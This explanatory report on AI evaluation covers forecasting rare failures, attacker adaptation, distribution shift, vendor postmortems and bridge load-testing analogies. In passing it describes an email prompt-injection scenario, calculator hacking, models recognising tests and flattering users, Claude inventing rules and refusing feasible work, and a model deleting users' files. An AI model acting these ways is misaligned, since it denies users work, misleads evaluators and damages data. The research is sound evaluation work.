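| 100 | 0.01% | −4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −3 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | −2.25 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | −1.69 |

Here the logarithm shrinks by a factor of 0.75 at each step. Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest probabilities in the test with −log(−log p), which turns this pattern into a straight line, and then fit a line to the results. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, which engineers use for things like floods.

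In their main experiments, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, intended to obtain instructions for making it. They made forecasts from small subsets of the prompts and checked them against the results from larger subsets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all the test sizes. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ones.

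A forecast within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that finds no failures, but it leaves a wide range. Most of these experiments also measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. That probability is easy to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

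The method fails if the mix of prompts in use differs from the mix in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that only the number of prompts changes, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. Their forecasts also depend on just ten prompts, so a different test set could give a different forecast. If one unusual kind of request causes most failures and the test contains no example of it, the forecast can't account for it. The researchers checked forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to ten million is a 10,000-fold increase.

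Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates and reliably predicted how likely a new set of prompts was to contain a very risky one. But they had randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test and the new set, so most of the "new" prompts were variations on ones they had already measured. This made the forecast easier than predicting what strangers will ask.

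### Determined attackers

All these estimates depend on prompts arriving independently of the model's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for those weaknesses and chooses prompts to exploit them. If a dangerous request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a script that sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and blocks the account. An attacker can also reword the request after each refusal, and the results for Phi-4 suggest how much that could help.

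Attackers can also make a rare failure much more common overnight. Users might accidentally type a wording that gets round the model's safeguards once in 10 million conversations. If someone posts that wording online and 1,000 people try it the next day, the failure becomes 1,000 times as common, even though the model hasn't changed. Wu and Hilton (2024) argue in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that failures on very rare inputs matter partly because a deliberate change in the mix of inputs can make them much more likely.

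A larger sample of past conversations would still miss attacks devised against the new model. It would contain more attacks, and some would still work, but people devised them against the old model, and the developer has probably trained the new one to resist many of them. Attackers will look for the weaknesses that remain, and red teamers can do the same before release.

For this kind of failure, the developer needs to measure how much skill, time and money an attack takes and whether the same attack works again, rather than how common the failure is in ordinary use. Red teamers can report their effort, as NIST asked them to do in its pilot. A finding that a skilled team needs three weeks to get past the safeguards would be useful, even though it can't be expressed as a percentage of conversations.

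### Dangerous abilities that few people seek

Some of the gravest risks come from what a model can do, even if no one has asked it to yet. Suppose a candidate model could guide a competent chemist through making a nerve agent. Perhaps five people in 100 million would seriously ask for this, and most of them wouldn't be competent chemists. A sample of a million conversations would probably contain no such request.

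A much larger sample might contain all of these requests and still not show whether the model has the knowledge to answer them. The model might refuse every one, which would show only that it follows its training. Or it might give a vague answer to a confused question, when an expert's follow-up questions would have drawn out the details. The developer needs to know what the model can do because safeguards can fail, someone may steal the model, and a later product may give it better tools.

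A dangerous-capability test measures this ability directly. Specialists write tasks that someone would have to complete to cause serious harm, or harmless tasks that require the same skills. To find out the most the model can do, the testers may use a version without its usual refusals and give it good tools and several attempts. A low score is reassuring only if they tried hard to get the model's best performance. Williams and colleagues, whose method is the main alternative, say traditional evaluations remain crucial for stress-testing and for catching rare, severe risks.

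This is the clearest case for a constructed test, because realism could make the test worse. If testers reproduced ordinary users' requests, they would measure how well the model helps people who don't know what to ask.

### Uses that don't exist yet

People stop asking a model for things it can't do. If the old model always lost track of long legal cases, lawyers will have stopped giving it long cases, and its logs will contain few of them. If it couldn't send email, nobody will have asked it to negotiate with a landlord on its own. When a more capable model can do these tasks, their share of use may grow quickly from almost nothing.

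If a use never occurred in past conversations, neither collecting more of them nor stratifying the sample will reveal it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even these corrections would be insufficient for severe risks that come from new abilities and that old conversations don't bring out. Old requests can still provoke some new behaviour, as they did with calculator hacking.

Before the release, a developer can write tasks that use the new abilities or invite a small group of people to try them. For example, the developer of an email agent can foresee, without any record of past use, that a stranger might write to a user and instruct the agent to forward the user's bank statements. A test with such a message lets the developer estimate how often the agent obeys, but the developer can only learn how often users receive these messages by watching what happens after the release.

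### What constructed tests can't find or count

Supporters of testing on real use can fairly object that constructed tests find what their designers imagine, while some failures, such as calculator hacking, come as a surprise. Red teamers and automated search programs can go beyond a list of expected failures, but someone still decides where they look and what counts as a success. Jones and colleagues note that a search for harmful behaviour can miss it by exploring the wrong kind of attack or by stopping at a poor solution. Wu and Hilton similarly note that importance sampling will probably estimate a failure rate of zero if the search can't find an input that triggers the failure, however common the failure is.

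Yang and colleagues point out that finding a failure does not show how common it is, and Jones and colleagues add that a search can turn up behaviour too rare ever to arise in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimating how common a failure is can hide a real problem, while overestimating it can waste auditors' effort.

Researchers can calculate a precise probability for a constructed test, but it applies only to the inputs they constructed. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers and measure how often those prompts make a model write far too much or repeat itself. To estimate how often rare cases occur, they raise the required severity in steps and multiply the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If one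 prompt in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of those reaches the second, the probability of reaching the second level is 1 in 100. They could estimate probabilities with as few as 200 replies and without access to the model's internals.

But their results varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. How often users encounter it still depends on the mix of requests they send. For example, if a red team finds that a model leaks passwords when someone asks in Welsh, the developer has to look at real conversations to find out how many people write in Welsh.

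## How are gaps between tested and actual use detected?

A developer with records of recent use can compare them with its test suite before testing a candidate model. The developer can then identify kinds of request that have no tests and estimate how many more kinds are missing from the records. The comparison can't show what people will start asking after the release or which faults engineers will introduce later, so the developer also has to keep measuring once people are using the model.

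### Requests without tests

The simplest audit sorts recent requests into groups and counts the tests for each. The developer draws a random sample of requests, and a language model writes a short description of what each person wanted. Another program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and groups the closest ones. The developer then assigns each test to the nearest group and looks for groups that have a sizeable share of use but few or no tests. Audits of public benchmarks are similar, but a developer can compare its tests with its own users' requests.

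The groups need to reflect the task as well as the topic. At the hypothetical clinic, a group called "diabetes" might combine requests for leaflets with questions about insulin doses. If all 40 tests in the group are leaflet requests, diabetes will look well covered even though nobody has tested the dangerous questions about doses. The program can also put a test in a group it barely resembles because every other group is even further away. A limit on the distance prevents this.

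If a group has only ten tests and the model passes them all, the failure rate for that kind of request could still be as high as 26%, by the same 95% calculation as for the clinic's dosage questions. The developer therefore needs to check how many tests each group has, and add tests first to the groups where a failure would do the most harm.

### Can a classifier tell tests from use?

Grouping finds only differences that the groups capture. A more general check is to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to tell test inputs from user inputs. The developer mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If its accuracy is no better than the 50% expected from guessing, this classifier has found no difference, though another one might.

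Even the best possible classifier can score close to 50% when something important is missing. Suppose the only difference between the test set and real use is in the mix of kinds. Then

**best possible accuracy = 50% + ½ × the share of inputs that would have to change kind for the two mixes to match**

The invented assistant's use is 70% summarising, 25% coding and 5% medical questions. Suppose a test set matches this mix except that it has no medical questions. About 5% of the test inputs would have to be of a different kind to match real use, so the best possible accuracy in telling test inputs from real ones is 52.5%. With 1,000 inputs held back for measuring accuracy, chance alone often produces a result that far from 50%. The developer could therefore conclude that the tests match real use, even though they omit the medical questions, which account for 37% of the failures.

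High accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a classifier may rely on features that don't affect the model's failures, such as the exam-style questions that helped GPT-5.2 recognise constructed tests in Williams and colleagues' experiment. With equal numbers of each, its labels were about 97% accurate at separating real conversations from constructed tests, and 49.9% accurate at separating real conversations from simulated ones. But the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to recognise tests in general and didn't train it on examples of real and simulated conversations, so a trained classifier might still separate the two.

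The individual inputs are often more useful than the classifier's accuracy. The developer can read the user requests that the classifier most confidently identified as real, since these look least like the test set. If they are long, badly spelt messages with part of an email pasted in, the developer can write similar tests and check whether the model fails them more often.

### How much use is still unseen?

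A sample of requests leaves out some kinds of request that occur in use, and the number of kinds that appear in it only once indicates how many. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

**share of further requests that will be of unseen kinds ≈ kinds that appear exactly once ÷ requests in the sample**

If a developer sorts 10,000 requests into kinds and 150 of them are each the only one of their kind, the developer can estimate that about 1.5% of further requests (150 ÷ 10,000) will be of kinds not yet seen. This works because if one request were removed from the sample at random, there would be a 1.5% chance that its kind didn't appear among the other 9,999, and a new request is in almost the same position as the removed one.

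In a service with ten million requests a day, 1.5% is 150,000 requests of kinds that the developer has never examined. They would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate if they all failed, or 0.3 points if they failed as often as the assistant's medical questions. The rule estimates only their share of use, so their failure rate remains unknown.

The estimate of unseen use also depends heavily on what counts as a kind of request. If the developer sorts the same 10,000 requests into summarising, coding and medical questions, no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero. If every different wording counts as a separate kind, perhaps 9,000 requests will be unique, and the estimate is 90%. A useful definition is narrow enough that passing a test on one request is good evidence about others of its kind. The developer can check this by splitting a kind in two and comparing the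 failure rates of the halves.

The rule assumes that new requests come independently from the same mix as the sample. If one person sent 40 messages about an unusual hobby, that hobby will appear common, so taking one request per user is safer. The rule also can't account for the new uses that a more capable model will attract.

### Measuring again after the release

After release, the developer repeats the measurement on live use with the same graders and compares the result with the forecast. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues decided in advance to measure the second and third weeks after release. This delay avoids the first days, when many people may be trying out the new model instead of using it normally.

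For this comparison, the developer needs the failure rate for each kind of request, because the overall rate can change with either the mix of requests or the failure rate for one kind. Suppose people learn that the invented assistant is good at explaining test results and start asking it more medical questions. The shares become 63% summarising, 22% coding and 15% medical questions, while the failure rates stay at 1%, 4% and 20%. The overall rate rises from 2.7% to 4.5% with no change in the model. It would also rise to 4.5% if the mix stayed the same and the coding failure rate went from 4% to about 11%.

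A change in the mix doesn't necessarily matter for failures. The table compares the rise in medical questions with an equally large move from summarising to coding:

| | Summarising | Coding | Medical questions | Overall failure rate | Best classifier's accuracy against the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.7% | 50% |
| More medical questions | 63% | 22% | 15% | 4.5% | 55% |
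| More coding | 60% | 35% | 5% | 3.0% | 55% |

The two changes would be equally easy for a classifier to detect, but the extra medical questions raise the failure rate about six times as much as the other change does.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 models on 4.68 million real prompts and tested them in 192 settings where the prompts came from a different time, user group or region. Even moderate shifts came with large drops in performance, averaging 73%, and drops were especially common when the prompts came from different groups or regions. The researchers consider such shifts a particular problem for specialised models with a narrow purpose or set of users. A general-purpose chatbot, trained on far more varied text, may lose much less. An average over many settings also doesn't show whether one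 particular change is harmful.

### Which weeks should the sample come from?

Failure rates can change a good deal even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly failure rates varied within each OpenAI deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. They excluded weeks with unusually little data, as well as GPT-5.4, because its data covered too short a part of its time in use. The median failure's rate varied more within one deployment than between successive models, but for the failures that changed most, the difference between models was larger.

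Users' requests may not have changed that much, because OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's hidden instructions and made other adjustments during the same periods. The comparison can't separate the effects of those updates from the effects of new requests. Some of the variation must also be chance. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. At a rate of 5.6 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 conversations, an average week would contain fewer than one.

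If the results are right, a developer should take prefixes from the most recent weeks, because the mix of requests in older conversations is different. Williams and colleagues had used long periods to cover more kinds of requests and account for seasonal changes, but they now think recent data may be better. But a short period can miss seasonal changes. A sample from August, for example, would contain little homework and might be a poor guide to September. A large developer can draw many conversations from recent weeks and add a smaller sample from the same season a year earlier.

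Variation in requests also complicates comparisons after a release. If failures rise in the new model's first month, the cause could be a change in requests rather than the new model. Keeping a small, randomly chosen share of users on the old model would help, because both models would then receive about the same mix of requests over the same period.

### What users noticed in 2025

Measurements cover only the failures that the developer has thought to count, so user complaints are an important second source. Users can notice that something has gone wrong before the developer knows what to look for. Complaints also miss some failures, because people don't complain about a wrong answer they believe, and many liked the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

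According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to report worse replies from Claude in early August 2025. At first the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, as the complaints became more frequent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

The earliest fault, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Another fault made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code for the company's chips,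 and sometimes caused a model to discard the most likely next word. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and a trial on a small group of users. It admitted that its evaluations didn't capture the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. It had also relied too much on noisy evaluations. Benchmarks could easily miss a fault of this size. Even if the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted had all led to wrong answers, a model's score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 500-question benchmark where the model usually scores 90%.

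Some users were affected much more than average, because once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went to the same one. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Others saw nothing unusual, which made the complaints look contradictory. Engineers often couldn't examine the failures, because Anthropic's privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

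Anthropic corrected the faults and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones. It added a check for unexpected characters before each change goes live. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, where the tests could catch a routing fault. It said it would build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

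### A similar case in 2026

Half a year later, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users noticed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
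- On 26 March, it tried to reduce the delay when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once at that point. A programming error deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more, and the text between tool calls to 25. It withdrew these limits four days later.

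Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A test suite that lacks the right tasks can therefore miss a drop in performance even after weeks of testing.

The deletion error was harder to catch because it occurred only after an hour's pause. A test that sent the right requests one after another would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid the error from Anthropic's staff, and InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports that employees were using different builds of the product from the public. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the exact public version. It will also run a broad set of tests for every change to the instructions and be more gradual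 in introducing changes that might affect the model's intelligence.

Users can do some of this measurement themselves. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. An audit like this can show that behaviour changed in the sessions examined, but not how many other users are affected.

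### Four causes that look alike

In both of Anthropic's cases, the system around the model had changed. Users would have made similar complaints if they had started asking harder questions. A rise in measured failures can also come from a faulty grader, and a failure that seems new may have been there all along without a test for it. Each explanation calls for a different check:

| Cause | Check | Result that supports it |
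|---|---|---|
| Changed requests | Send old and recent requests through the same version of the product | The product fails more often on the recent requests |
| Changed system around the model | Send the same requests through the old and current versions, with the model unchanged | The current version fails more often |
| Faulty grader | Have people label random replies from both periods without seeing the grader's labels | People disagree with the grader about whether failures rose |
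| Failure always present but never tested | Run a new test for it on the old version, and look for similar requests in old records | The old version fails as often, and people were already making such requests |

Checking the grader first makes sense because the other comparisons usually depend on it. People need to read replies that the grader passed as well as those it flagged, or they will find only its false alarms. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, gives an example from a digital receptionist at a financial institution. An automatic judge scored 81 answers to 27 questions, each asked in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, and gave them an average of 23.15 points out of 24. But it labelled some answers "excellent" despite giving them low scores, and its scores for 14 of the questions differed between languages, by as much as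 9 points. The judge also had to rate consistency between languages while seeing only one answer at a time, which is impossible. The pilot is small, and Meng works for a technology company, but a developer can easily look for the same contradictions in its own grader.

The checks for changed requests and a changed system are a version of the split that Williams and colleagues used for their forecast errors. A developer can run these checks only if it has kept old requests and a working copy of the old product.

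*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent Codex in autumn 2025. The company moved its employees to the same setup as its customers and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the reply. It tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed those machines. It also tested successive versions of the software and two months of changes to the instructions, but found no decline that would explain the complaints.

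Part of the explanation was a change in how people used Codex. More sessions ran so long that the agent had to replace the conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that it performed worse as the number of summaries rose. People were also connecting more outside tools. A fault in how the model chose its words made it switch languages mid-sentence, but this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team concluded that several small problems and changes in use were responsible, and found no single large cause.

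The investigation also found that the software had begun to add two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools. A classifier could have used these line breaks to separate the old inputs from the new ones perfectly, but after further analysis the team concluded that they didn't affect performance.

In November 2026, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work by leaving tasks unfinished. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports the company's reply. A spokesman, Edwin Arbus, suggested that on long jobs Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it could do. Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in models without the latest training changes, which is evidence that those changes didn't create the behaviour,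 although it could still have become more common.

A new model may perform worse than an earlier one in actual use. In Anthropic's tests, the new Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Further tests showed that different instructions and supporting software could reduce early stops, so the system around the model also played a part. Users can't separate these causes because they can't hold the system constant. For two days in June 2026, Anthropic restricted some requests about building advanced language models without telling the people who made them. It later called this a mistake and estimated that it had affected about 0.03% of traffic.

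Complaints are most useful when they reveal the exact conditions of a failure. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. This happened most often when people gave Codex full access to their computer without the usual protections. The model would try to define a temporary folder using the setting that identifies the user's main folder, then delete the main folder by mistake. A random sample of sessions might not include this failure, but a tester who knows the conditions can recreate them on a machine with nothing valuable on it. Running earlier models under the same conditions would show whether the failure was new.

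Meng proposes recording each confirmed failure with its circumstances, fixing it, and adding it to a set of tests that the developer runs on every later version. These tests will catch old failures that return. But they will mostly cover failures that somebody noticed and reported, so the share of tests a new model fails doesn't measure how often it fails in actual use.

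## How far do comparisons with bridges, power stations and aircraft hold?

Before engineers open a bridge to the public, they decide on the heaviest load it should carry and show that it can carry that load with a safety margin. They do not first collect data on how people use it. If developers could approve AI systems in the same way, they could rely on a few severe constructed tests and would have much less need for samples of real use.

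### How engineers accept a structure

The design load is the greatest load a structure has to carry in service. A bridge designer doesn't need an operational profile of the bridge's traffic, because a bridge that can hold its densest crowd can usually hold a thinner one. The designer adds a safety margin to allow for weak materials, poor workmanship and calculation errors. For example, a footbridge with a design load of 1,000 people might be strong enough for 1,500. Before it opens, engineers can apply a proof load, such as water tanks that weigh as much as 1,100 people, and measure how far the deck bends and whether it springs back. Inspectors then look for cracks and corrosion for as long as the bridge is in use. *Stress Testing Governance* (Van Loo, 2022) traces stress tests to the sixteenth century, when engineers began to work out whether a structure might break in a storm, an earthquake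 or a flood.

A power station has too many interacting parts for a single load test, so its staff commission it, which means bringing it into service through a series of checks. According to *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants*, a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, staff use commissioning to verify that each system meets its acceptance criteria and to record baseline measurements for later comparison. They also use it to try out the operating and emergency procedures as far as they can, and to get to know the plant.

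Aircraft tests have a fixed order too. ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025), course material from an American aviation trade association, reproduces the rule. Before the official flight tests, a manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, has completed its ground tests and matches its approved design. It must also have sent a flight test report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

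### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When it was crowded, it swayed sideways so much that many people held on to the handrails. Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the firm that engineered it, write in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that its vertical movements were within normal limits, as they had predicted, but its sideways movements were much larger than expected. The bridge closed after two days.

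According to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*, the designers had considered how crowds push both downwards and sideways, but had not anticipated people walking in step. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) write in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that engineers paid little attention to sideways forces because a walker's sideways push is roughly a tenth of the downward one, and because engineers assumed that the pushes of people out of step would mostly cancel.

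Arup measured the push by having people walk on moving surfaces in laboratories and then on the bridge itself, starting with a crowd of 100 in July 2000. It found that

**average sideways force from each walker = a constant × the sideways speed of the deck**

The faster the deck moves, the harder people push it in the direction it is already going. Each walker therefore cancels some of the bridge's damping, its tendency to lose vibration. In the notation of Belykh and colleagues, simplified here,

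**remaining damping = the bridge's own damping − number of walkers × damping that each one cancels**

Once the remaining damping falls below zero, any small movement grows. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) gives the critical number for the Millennium Bridge as about 165 people, so the formula implies:

| People walking on the bridge | Share of its own damping that remains |
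|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 150 | 9% |
| 165 | 0% |
| 200 | −21% |

A trial with 150 people could have gone well. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith found no sign of the effect below the critical number, and they warn that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds "is not a guide to its future performance" once the crowd reaches that number. Water tanks as heavy as 2,000 people wouldn't have revealed the effect either, because it depends on people walking.

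Researchers still disagree about why people push this way. Arup's engineers thought walkers fall into step with a moving deck because it is more comfortable, and *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* (2025) gives a similar explanation. Belykh and colleagues reviewed reports on almost 30 bridges and found little evidence of people walking in step. They argue that two people walking out of step on a still deck push it equally hard in opposite directions. If the deck moves left beneath them, the angles of their legs change, one push grows and the other shrinks, and the difference pushes the deck further left. People may fall into step, but only after the swaying has begun.

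Arup could repair the bridge without settling this question, because it knew how hard people push on the deck when it moves at a given speed. The repair used 37 viscous dampers, which resist motion by forcing fluid through small openings. They were designed to raise the bridge's damping from about 0.5% to 20% of the critical level, at which a structure stops oscillating. Arup designed for a load of two people per square metre, compared with a peak of 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day.

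Arup tested a prototype first with a mechanical shaker and then with 300 of its own staff (Bridge Design & Engineering, *Three hundred test Millennium Bridge solution*, 2000). Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001) that the prototype performed as they had predicted. Taylor describes the final tests in *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge*.

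| Test | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2000 | A mechanical shaker, then 300 people | Agreed with predictions |
| January 2002 | 700 people at various speeds, up to 1 per square metre | Nothing unusual |
| 27–29 January 2002 | An unplanned storm, with gusts of about 120 km/h | Nothing unusual |
| 30 January 2002 | 2,000 people, 1.5 per square metre | Peak acceleration of 0.006 g, compared with up to 0.25 g on opening day |

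The last test used office workers on their way home. Pacers with flags led them across the bridge at three speeds, while rescue boats waited downstream. For a fourth crossing, the organisers told the crowd that there was more food off the bridge, first come, first served, and let people walk as they liked. The paced crossings were constructed tests of particular speeds. The fourth was closer to a field test, which was useful because people had also walked at their own pace on opening day.

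Taylor's company made the dampers, so he had an interest in a good result, but the fall in acceleration was about what theory predicted. For a simple vibrating structure under a steady push, the size of the movement is inversely proportional to the damping, so raising the damping from 0.5% to 20% should reduce the movement by a factor of 40. The measured acceleration fell by a factor of about 42. The match is partly luck, because a crowd's push isn't steady.

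The test applied only three-quarters of the design load. For denser crowds, Arup could rely on its formula and on its finding from earlier tests that the forces fall above about 1.8 people per square metre, because people can hardly walk.

Even a fixed structure can therefore need testing with people if they respond to how it behaves. Engineers wouldn't have found the swaying by recording footsteps on firm pavement and applying them to a simulation of the bridge, because the extra push appears only when the deck moves. Replaying old conversations to a new AI model has the same weakness, since the recorded users were responding to the old model. Footbridges differ from AI systems in that people can do only a few things on them. Once Arup had measured how people walk on a moving deck, it could check other bridges for the same fault. Any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 cycles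 per second can have it.

### What makes a load test informative

A load test works partly because engineers can measure the load, for example in people per square metre. AI developers have no comparable measure of how demanding a conversation is. According to Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, systems that generate text or images are harder to evaluate partly because they accept a wide range of inputs, produce diverse outputs and have many uses. A 50-page contract is a longer input than a question about a child's fever, but it isn't necessarily harder to handle, and a mistake isn't necessarily more dangerous.

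The nearest equivalent to a design load is a separate limit on the failure rate for each kind of request. The invented assistant with three kinds of use fails on 20% of medical questions, its worst kind, so its overall failure rate can't exceed 20% for any mix of the three. If its developer got every kind below 2%, the overall rate would stay below 2% for any mix. The developer would then not need to know the mix, just as a bridge designer doesn't need to know how many people cross each day. But the limits hold only for the kinds of request on the list, and only if the tests within each kind resemble what people ask.

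Engineers can also rely on a bridge being much the same the day after a test, although it does change with age. Belykh and colleagues describe Squibb Park Bridge, a wooden footbridge in Brooklyn that opened in 2013 and later closed for repairs because its increasing bounce and sway had become a safety concern. It reopened in 2017 but was taken down two years later because of doubts about its structure. Regular inspections can catch changes like these, but an AI product can change in an afternoon. In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code within about six weeks that led to complaints from users.

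A bridge that holds a heavy still load will normally hold a lighter one, but a language model that solves harder problems may still fail on easier ones. For example, the model that Kim and colleagues tested on a school problem about juggling balls kept making mistakes when it had to multiply by 2/7. A more capable model will probably have fewer such weaknesses, but testers can't tell from its score on harder mathematics which ones remain. The rule can also fail for bridges when the load is a moving crowd. People push less when they are packed tightly together, so the densest crowd isn't necessarily the hardest test.

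Finally, bridge engineers know enough physics to predict what will happen under loads they haven't tested. Jones and colleagues try to do something similar for language models by forecasting rare failures, but they extend a pattern observed in particular sets of prompts, and nobody has a theory to show that it will hold for different ones. Aviation regulators have the same problem. Christensen (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, reports that a proposed procedure for developing and checking AI in aircraft applies only to supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards such as users' ratings.

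Pedestrians respond to a bridge, but hardly any try to make it collapse, whereas people do look for prompts that will make a model misbehave. A proof load can be made public because a bridge can't adapt to it, but a developer may train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a familiar test. Bank regulators face a similar problem. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in 2023, a Federal Reserve official noted that regulators can change the scenario in a stress test, which makes the resulting rules harder for banks to game. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) favours publishing more about stress tests but warns that too much disclosure encourages strategic behaviour.

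### Testing in eight other fields

In December 2024, Microsoft brought together experts from eight fields to ask what AI developers could learn from how each field tests, and summarised the results in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. Civil aviation, nuclear energy, medicines and medical devices have strict tests before release, which give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. Testing in cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more adaptive, because the risks depend on a changing environment. The other two fields, genome editing and nanoscience, produce general-purpose technologies whose risks depend on how they are used.

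Alp, who wrote the aviation study, says manufacturers test to develop a design, to check that it works and is robust, to show the authorities that it complies with the rules, and to confirm that each aircraft matches the design. But they can show compliance for some features without a test, through analysis, inspection, earlier findings or the way they have arranged the system. AI developers can sometimes argue from how a system is arranged too. If a customer-service chatbot has no means of issuing refunds, nobody has to estimate how often it will issue a wrong one. This gives stronger assurance than any number of successful conversations, and it still holds after the model changes.

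In their nuclear study, Cantero, Poletto Antonacci and colleagues distinguish prescriptive rules, which specify how to do something, from performance-based rules, which set a limit on risk and let the designer choose how to meet it. Performance-based rules suit AI better, because a prescribed method could be out of date within months. For instance, a regulator could limit how often a system may give a wrong dose and let developers decide how to stay within that limit. But someone then has to measure the error rate, and the result depends on whose questions are in the test.

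Strict regulation can also slow the adoption of new technology. *Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* (2024) reports that nuclear plants have been much slower than other industries to automate their controls over the past 30 years, partly because of very specific regulations. That delay may be worth accepting in a nuclear plant, but it would be harder to justify for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

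In a Microsoft podcast, Amanda Craig Deckard of the company's Office of Responsible AI says that drug companies don't always carry out the monitoring and tests required after a medicine goes on sale. The experts she consulted attributed this partly to incentives, since testing is mainly a condition of entering the market, and partly to regulators' limited resources. If AI regulators copied this arrangement, developers might test heavily before release but too little afterwards to notice when people's requests changed.

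In cybersecurity, much of the testing happens after release. Outside researchers look for weaknesses in products already in use and report them to the companies that can fix them, and some companies pay for each report through a "bug bounty". Craig Deckard suspects that this system developed partly because software companies did less testing before release. She wants AI developers to do both kinds, but acknowledges that they will have to divide limited resources between the two.

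Bank stress tests are adaptive, but they can still force a bank to act. Judge, who wrote the case study, explains that a regulator usually supplies a scenario such as a deep recession, the bank supplies its data, and the regulator uses its own model to estimate whether the bank would still have enough capital to absorb losses. A bank that falls short usually has to build up capital by cutting dividends or buying back fewer shares. After a bad result, an AI regulator could similarly require a developer to add safeguards or restrict a model's use, without banning the model.

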